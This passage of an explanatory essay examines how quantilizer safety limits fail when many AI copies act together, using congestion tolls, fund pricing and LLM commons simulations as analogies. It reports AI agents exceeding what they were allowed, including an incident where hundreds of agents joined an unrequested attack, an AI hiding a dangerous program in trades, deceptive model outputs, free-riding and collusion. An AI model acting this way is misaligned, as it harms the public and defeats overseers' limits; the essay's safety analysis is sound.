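| 0.25 | 4% | 40 | about 7% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 50 | about 52% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100 | above 99.999999% |

Each 0.1-quantilizer acts only ten times as often as a person, but replacing the people with quantilizers raises the chance of disaster by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. Acting independently makes disaster less likely with people but more likely with quantilizers, because the number who act stays close to ten among people and close to 100 among quantilizers. If the quantilizers were copies that all made the same random draw, they would cause the disaster only 10% of the time.

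A gradual rollout might give little warning. With 100 quantilizers among 900 people, an average of 19 agents act and the chance of disaster is still below one in 100 million. With 450 quantilizers, the average is just over 50, and a disaster is slightly more likely than not.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes the general point that agents can each be provably safe alone and still be unsafe as a group.

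### Two games are not one game

In 2015, Taylor described the same problem with just two choices. In each of two games, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. In the base distribution, every number is equally likely.

A 1/8-quantilizer that treats the games separately picks a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. If it treats them as one decision, it ranks pairs of numbers by their total and picks from the best eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It might then choose 0.6 and 0.95, a pair it would never choose if it treated the games separately.

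Suppose the only hidden cost arises when both numbers are above 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time. With separate quantilizing it always happens, so the expected cost is 64 times as high. With joint quantilizing it happens 1/8 of the time, so the expected cost is eight times as high, which equals the 1/q limit.

Separate quantilizing produces a higher average total utility (1.875) than the joint choice (1.67) or the base distribution (1). It does this by choosing pairs that are too rare in the base distribution for the joint limit to allow.

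When N copies of a q-quantilizer choose separately, the limit on their total expected harm is (1/q)ᴺ times the expected harm under the base distribution. For 1,000 copies of a 0.1-quantilizer, that multiplier is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee is useless.

### When costs add up

Taylor also identified a condition that makes separate quantilizing acceptable. Suppose the cost of two choices is the sum of a cost for each:

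c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂).

Harm is *additive* when the total is the sum of the harms from each choice. Quantilizing raises the expected harm from each choice by a factor of at most 1/q, so it raises the expected total by at most the same factor, however many choices there are. When many agents take the same action, additivity means that total harm grows in a straight line with the number of agents. This is also when counting a fixed amount of harm per action gives the right total.

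The 1/q limit on how much a quantilizer can multiply expected harm no longer holds when the harm depends on pairs of agents. Suppose each office worker on speakerphone disturbs every other worker who is also on a call. If 1,000 workers each have a 1% chance of being on speakerphone, they cause about 100 disturbances on average. Raising that chance to 10% multiplies the calls by ten but the disturbances by 100, to about 10,000. In general, if agents choose independently and each part of the harm depends on at most k of them, quantilizing each agent separately can multiply the expected harm by up to (1/q)ᵏ.

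Taylor warned that assuming additive costs could be dangerous. In her example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The AI could choose a sequence of trades that encodes a dangerous AI.

Random trading would produce that exact sequence of trades with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Someone who assumed additive costs would still conclude that this AI was at most twice as costly as random trading, because each trade had a 50% chance under the base distribution.

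Taylor noted that quantilizers choosing independently would not write such a program, and suspected that independent quantilizing was usually safe. She asked whether some condition could allow it while ruling out the hidden program. The threshold example suggests that such a condition would also have to rule out some ordinary groups of quantilizers, because the 1,000 in that example almost always cause the disaster even though they choose independently and send no coded message.

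Copyright researchers have run into a similar problem. Under a standard called near access-freeness, a model can be at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce something close to a protected work as a safe model that never saw that work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that this limit gives no guarantee over many prompts. A model can meet the standard on every prompt while revealing k bits of its training data each time, so a user with a fixed list of prompts can recover a text word for word.

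### Many choices by one agent

The same mathematics applies to one agent that makes 1,000 choices in a row. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem in theory by treating a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, as a single action. The limit then applies to the policy instead of to each step.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a related idea on AI agents that learn by trial and error. It compared two penalties for departing from a trusted policy. The first was based on how much the agent's actions in each situation differed from the policy's. The second was based on how much the whole distribution of situations and actions differed, which takes account of where a series of small changes leads.

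In one simulation, the agent gave insulin to people with diabetes, and its flawed score put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than usual at each step eventually pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median result on a true measure of patients' health, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Health score |
|---|---|
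| Trusted policy, with no further training | −72,600 |
| Flawed score, no penalty | −599,000 |
| Flawed score, penalty on each action | −74,800 |
| Flawed score, penalty on the whole distribution | −47,600 |

Penalizing each action separately prevented most of the damage but left patients slightly worse off than under the trusted policy. In a traffic simulation, this penalty and one on the whole distribution performed much more similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on the whole distribution can guarantee how well an agent does on the true goal, whereas almost no penalty on separate actions can.

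The researcher Vanessa Kosoy adapted quantilization to tasks with many steps by assuming that each situation the agent passes through carries a hidden penalty and that these penalties add up. The safety guarantee then depends on how much more often the agent reaches a situation than a person would. Under this assumption, a computer can find the best policy efficiently.

In Kosoy's version, a cost can depend on how crowded a road is, because the situation can include the crowd. But the method assumes fixed rules for how one situation leads to the next. For one driver among 1,000, those rules depend on how the other 999 behave, so the rules change if the others become quantilizers too.

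### Choosing for all the copies at once

Quantilizing the joint action of all the copies restores the 1/q limit. A central system could draw many complete plans for all 1,000 agents from a base distribution and pick one at random from the best tenth. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so expected harm would be at most ten times as high, whatever the shape of the harm curve.

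In the threshold example, the chance of disaster would stay below one in 10¹⁷. If each agent who acts gains 10, and nothing else affects utility, about 16 agents would act on average and gain 160 in total. That is more than the 100 people gain, but much less than the 490 a planner who knew the threshold could safely gain.

Joint quantilizing can also help agents spread out. Suppose 50 commuters choose between the two identical roads in Ezaki and colleagues' study, and the base distribution is a coin toss for each commuter. If each is a 0.5-quantilizer that prefers the road that was emptier yesterday, they all take that road and each trip takes 100 minutes. A joint 0.1-quantilizer that ranks plans by average travel time always splits them evenly, because 11% of coin-toss results are even splits, so the best 10% are all even splits. Each trip then takes 60 minutes.

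The price is that each agent usually gains very little. Suppose the agents' utilities add up, are independent under the base distribution and follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of the top tenth of a normal distribution is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that quantilizes alone gains 1.755σ. The total for N agents has a standard deviation of only √N × σ, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A joint quantilizer therefore gains 1.755 × √N × σ in total, or

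1.755σ / √N per agent.

For 1,000 agents, this is about 3% of what each would gain by quantilizing separately. The table shows average earnings per agent if people earn £100 on average with a standard deviation of £20.

| How the 1,000 agents choose | Earnings per agent | Limit on group harm, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| As people do | £100.00 | 1 |
| Separately, q = 0.1 | £135.10 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
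| Separately, q = 0.9977 | £100.14 | 10 |
| Jointly, q = 0.1 | £101.11 | 10 |

Separate quantilizers could guarantee the same tenfold limit only if each discarded no more than the worst 0.23% of its actions (third row). Each would then gain about an eighth as much as under the joint choice.

Searching harder for a good plan is not a practical way around this, because under the same assumptions fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ plans would earn as much as 1,000 separate quantilizers do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* already considers running a single quantilizer to take a lot of computation for a small improvement.

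A limit on the whole distribution can also block changes that people would want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined a penalty of the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. In many cases, no penalty strength favoured the intended behaviour over both the safe starting policy and a harmful shortcut.

The joint choice also has to include everyone who could contribute to the harm. Suppose 50 companies run 20 agents each, and each company jointly quantilizes its own agents with q = 0.1. Under the base distribution, there is an 18% chance that at least one of a company's 20 agents acts. If the utility function rewards only acting, every plan in the company's best tenth has at least one agent acting. Across the 50 companies, at least 50 agents then always act, which reaches the threshold even though each company stays within its own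 limit.

### A base distribution for a whole group

A joint quantilizer requires a model of how groups of people behave, which is harder to learn than a model of how one person behaves. A year of market records covers about 250 trading days, so it includes only about 25 days from the best tenth and may not include a crash.

Groups of people also sometimes panic together. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, enough people act to cause the harm of 1,000,000. The average harm is then 1,000 a day, and a joint 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 10,000 by causing a panic on one day in 100. It would do so if its utility function ranked panic days highly, perhaps because its own agents profited by selling first.

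A developer could exclude panics by drawing each agent's action independently from records of individual people, but this would also exclude useful coordination. For example, if each driver's action were drawn independently from records of British and American drivers, many would drive on the left and many on the right of the same road.

Another option is to learn the base distribution with a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would do a task. But taking the best of many samples makes strange ones more likely, including ones in which the model plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person.

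A developer could also run many agents together and record what they do, but groups of AI agents can behave in ways nobody intended. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack nobody had asked for. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Some of those that joined had first reasoned carefully and cited their instructions.

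A learned base distribution is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, led by a different Cohen) studied agents that must stay close to an ideal statistical imitation of trusted people. When something happens for the first time, the imitation cannot rule out simple actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability. An agent pursuing a high score can then take those actions without departing far from the imitation. A quantilizer would have a similar weakness, because its limit is relative to what the imitation would do. If people would never take an action but the imitation takes it 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer can take it 10% of the time.

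Cohen and colleagues measure how far an agent departs from the imitation over its whole lifetime, in a unit equivalent to bits. A single 0.1-quantilized choice can depart by at most 3.3 bits. An agent that makes 1,000 such choices separately can depart by about 3,300 bits, which leaves far more room for the behaviour they warn about. They prove that a large amount of training data does not remove the problem, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A market where thousands of copies of one agent trade with each other could be such an event.

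They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a trusted person would do. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they could not test it. The imitator might also fail to help with crowds of copies, because an agent that sees only its own task might find it familiar and have no reason to ask, even if 999 others were doing the same thing.

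## What happened when actions were charged or judged by how many others take them

Cities and investment funds already charge people for actions whose harm depends on how many others take them. These charges are cruder than the theoretical ones, but real drivers and investors have had to respond to them.

### New York's toll

On 5 January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its centre. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. At other times they pay a quarter of that. The charge for taxis is 75 cents a trip, and for ride-hailing cars it is $1.50.

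The toll is close to a fixed cost. It does not change with the number of cars on the road on a given day, and its two rates reflect only that roads are usually busier in the daytime. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes as far from the theoretical ideal because they cover only some roads and times, often at a flat rate.

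Even so, traffic fell. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's public transport and receives the toll money, reports in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll. The MTA estimated that baseline from counts in October 2022 and October 2023, adjusted for the season.

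The toll's estimated effect on speed depends on the comparison. The MTA found that traffic in and around the zone moved 4.6% faster than a year earlier. Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data from other large American cities to estimate how fast traffic in the zone would have moved without the toll, and found that the toll raised speeds there by 11%. If both figures are right, traffic would have slowed by about 6% without the toll, though the figures cover somewhat different roads and months.

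A third measure, the city's figure for yellow-taxi speeds, looks worse. It has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in the city's open records, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026). Yet weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below those of a year earlier. The number of vehicles that enter the zone doesn't determine how far they drive inside it or how many are there at once.

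Cook and colleagues found that the gain in speed fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that. They suggest that some drivers came back when they learned that the roads were quicker, as expected when actions are strategic substitutes. Returning drivers can use up the whole gain from a new road, but a toll keeps each trip more expensive, so some drivers stay away permanently.

The same toll can also prevent very different amounts of delay. An earlier draft, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), compared two of the main routes into the zone. Car density changed by a similar amount on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed changed by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge. The bridge had been at a density where removing a few cars makes a large difference to speed.

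### Who pays and who gains

Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll pushed traffic onto roads just outside the zone. Before it began, most economists in one survey were unsure whether it would. Speeds rose by 6.4% on outside roads where at least 80% of drivers also used roads in the zone, and by 1–1.5% on highways and main roads where fewer than 20% did. Untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so these small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers.

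The drivers who pay the toll save little time. The average trip into the zone took 36 minutes before the toll and became 3.7% faster, which saves a little over a minute. Trips out of the zone became 6.2% faster. If the trip home also took 36 minutes, a driver who pays $9 saves between three and four minutes a day. By the end of October 2025, the toll had raised $468 million after costs, and New York spends this revenue on public transport.

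Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the toll falls too heavily on private cars, which are a minority of the traffic in the zone. They think a taxi trip probably causes about as much congestion as a trip by private car, yet a driver pays as much for one day as passengers pay for 12 taxi trips. The city charges most drivers for entering the zone, although the congestion comes from driving within it. Later figures from SparkyData fit their argument. Weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% between 2025 and 2026, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total.

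Drivers also changed when they entered. On weekdays, entries rose above their pre-toll level only between 4 a.m. and 5 a.m., just before the full rate begins, and fell well below it in the next hour. This shift did no harm, because the streets have plenty of room before dawn.

### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm provides better evidence of cause and effect because it switched its charge on and off. During a trial in the first seven months of 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth (Eliasson et al., 2009). Much of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell again after the city made the charge permanent in 2007.

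The draft by Cook and colleagues reports that 36% of Stockholm's residents supported the congestion charge before it started and 66% did a year later. Support in New York also grew after its charge began. Cook and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dreyfuss that attributes this to people's difficulty predicting how traffic will change once everyone faces the charge. If that is right, people misjudge such a policy because they picture themselves paying to drive on the same crowded roads as before.

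### Making investors pay for leaving

An investor in a typical bond fund can sell shares back to the fund on any working day, at a price based on the quoted value of its bonds. If many investors leave, the fund has to sell bonds for less than that value, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

Suppose a fund has 100 million shares worth £1 each, and it gets 2% less than the quoted value whenever it sells bonds. To cover this cost, *swing pricing* lowers the price for people who leave, so they would get 98p a share. The table shows what each remaining share is worth after they leave.

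| Investors who leave | Ordinary pricing | Swing pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5p | £1 |
| 50% | 98.0p | £1 |
| 80% | 91.8p | £1 |

Under ordinary pricing, each investor who leaves gives the others more reason to leave, as in a bank run. With swing pricing, the fund pays departing investors only the 98p it gets for selling bonds quoted at £1, so the remaining investors lose nothing. The fee that protected the invented bank worked the same way.

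Under swing pricing, the price an investor gets depends on how much money others add or withdraw that day. If others put in as much as the investor takes out, the exit costs the fund nothing because it doesn't have to sell any bonds, and the price need not change. Many funds adjust the price only when net withdrawals pass a certain level, which managers usually keep secret so that investors can't time their exit to avoid the adjustment.

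Jin, Kacperczyk, Kahraman and Suntheim (2022), in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds*, tested the idea with records of investors' transactions in British corporate bond funds. They found that swing pricing removed the advantage of leaving first and significantly reduced withdrawals when markets were under stress. In calm periods the effect on fund flows reversed, because the price adjustments made a fund's returns follow its benchmark less closely. Funds choose their own pricing rules, so part of the difference may come from other ways in which funds that use swing pricing differ from those that don't.

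The method also relies on a good estimate of the selling cost, which is hardest to make in a crisis. Suppose half the investors leave the example fund when bonds are selling for 5% below their quoted value, but the manager deducts only 2%. Those who leave get 98p, while those who stay are left with about 97p, so investors are still better off leaving.

### A fee that investors could see coming

Money market funds lend for very short periods, and companies use them much like bank accounts. In 2008, investors rushed to withdraw their money from them. In 2014 the SEC, the main US financial markets regulator, adopted rules meant to slow any future run. The rules took full effect in 2016.

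The rules relied on a fund's *weekly liquid assets*, the share of its holdings that it could turn into cash within a week. If this share fell below 30%, a fund that lent to companies or banks could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw their money. It could also stop withdrawals for up to ten working days, which was called a "gate". Funds had to publish their weekly liquid assets every day.

Consider a fund with 100 units, 40 of them liquid, that pays withdrawals from its liquid assets. After w withdrawals, its liquid share is

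(40 − w) / (100 − w),

which drops below 30% at the fifteenth withdrawal. The first 14 investors leave at no cost. The sixteenth might have to pay 2% or wait two weeks for the money, so anyone who expects 15 others to leave has a good reason to go before them. A fund that starts with 60 liquid units doesn't reach the trigger until the forty-third withdrawal, so its investors have less to fear.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic tested these rules in March 2020. In about two weeks, large investors withdrew roughly 30% of the money in the publicly offered funds of this type that served them. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that funds closer to the trigger suffered larger withdrawals and concluded that the rules had made the run worse. No fund actually charged the fee or closed its gate, so the possibility alone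 seems to have worsened the run. But investors might have left the less liquid funds first even without the rules, so the gap between funds doesn't show how much of the run the rules caused. The run eased after the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' assets.

In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and stopped linking fees to weekly liquid assets. It had proposed swing pricing but settled on a simpler fee. Funds of this type for large investors must now charge the fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund, unless the cost of selling assets is negligible. The fee covers the estimated cost, and everyone who withdraws that day pays it.

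Investors can't avoid the new fee by withdrawing early in the day, because the fund counts the whole day's withdrawals before applying it. But an investor who expects a rush of withdrawals tomorrow can still gain by withdrawing today.

The drivers who entered Manhattan before 5 a.m. and the fund investors of March 2020 both had reason to act before a charge began. Early drivers don't make the toll start any sooner, but each early withdrawal brings the fund closer to its trigger and gives everyone else more reason to hurry. A visible threshold is dangerous when acting early brings it closer. Copies of one AI model could increase the danger, since they would all read the same published figure and might choose the same moment to leave.

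### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Some people hold back from an action, even when there is no charge for it, because they imagine everyone doing it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this explains people's moral judgments. In its main example, a man wants to fish with a new, more powerful hook. The lake can withstand a few such hooks, but the fish will die out if many people use them.

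The team varied how many other people would like to use the hook. Participants found the man's action less acceptable when more others were interested, and children showed a similar pattern. His own fishing was harmless either way, so anyone who judged him only by the damage he did, or by a simple rule for or against new hooks, would have given the same answer each time.

Participants in this study imagined what would happen if everyone who *wanted* to use the hook felt free to do so. That is a more lenient test than imagining everybody uses it, and it can be more accurate. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 agents in the threshold example have any use for the action. It takes 50 to cause the disaster, so all 40 can safely act, but someone who imagined all 1,000 acting would forbid it.

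The lenient test requires estimating how many others want to act. For copies of one model with the same task, the two tests should usually agree, because if one copy wants to act, the rest probably do too.

### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that gives LLM agents a similar problem. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The game lasts at most 12 months.

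If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so each catches 120 tons over the year. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40. The agents catch all 40 in the third month, and each ends the year with 32 tons. Taking 20% more than the sustainable amount reduces each agent's catch for the year by almost three-quarters.

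Most of the models failed. Even the best one kept the resource going to the end in fewer than 54% of games. The team then added to the agents' reasoning the point that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from moral reasoning, because the added statement also told the agents the largest catch the lake could sustain. That number is the important part of the harm curve, and the agents would otherwise have had to work it out. Piatti and colleagues traced most of the failures to models that could not predict the long-term effects of their actions on the group, so the number alone may have helped a lot.

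A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) supports that reading. It found that large models could preserve the resource even without the added reasoning, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

Better reasoning doesn't always help a group, though. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had LLM agents decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, with the option of joining an institution that let members punish or reward one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little and relied on what others put in. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current systems behave.

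The lake is also an easier case for universalizing than Ezaki and colleagues' two roads, because the best plan for the lake is for everyone to take the same amount.

### What the Bank of England is considering

Central banks are starting to study how AI agents would behave together in financial markets. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the Bank's plans in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She was replying to a parliamentary committee that had called for AI-specific stress tests.

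She wrote that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a market crisis worse. She added that the work "could also explore" how agents' objective functions, which define what they try to achieve, should take account of public policy. In June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) named the partners as Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Breeden again said the work could explore the question about objectives, so the Bank has raised the idea but not announced a study of it.

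BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces a simulation that will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on language models, to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. It reports no results. An experiment like this could help separate the effect of a shared language model from that of a shared risk rule. Saurabh Kohli's simulation suggests that the shared rule can matter more.

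A public aim in an agent's objective would amount to a per-action penalty that the agent applies to itself. For example, its developer could subtract points for selling when prices are falling fast. The developer would face the same trade-offs between fixed, marginal and universalized penalties as a regulator who sets a charge.

Firms would also have little reason to adopt such a penalty on their own. An agent that holds its shares while its rivals sell protects the market at its owner's expense. Swing pricing avoids this problem because the fund charges everyone who leaves, whatever their objectives.

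Breeden also warned that agents' objectives could drift from what their designers or the public wanted. A penalty in an agent's objective would not help if the agent had stopped pursuing that objective.

The danger is mostly still ahead. In April, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. In June, she said that trading firms were mainly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In October, the Bank of England was considering a stress test (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee,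 also warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

The Bank has already run stress simulations of this kind, with several rounds in which financial firms learn what the others have done and then respond.

Breeden also raised the possibility in her speech of a circuit breaker or "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Its designers would face the same problem as the writers of the 2014 money market rules. If agents know how far prices must fall before trading stops, they have a reason to sell just before that point, and their sales would push prices towards it.
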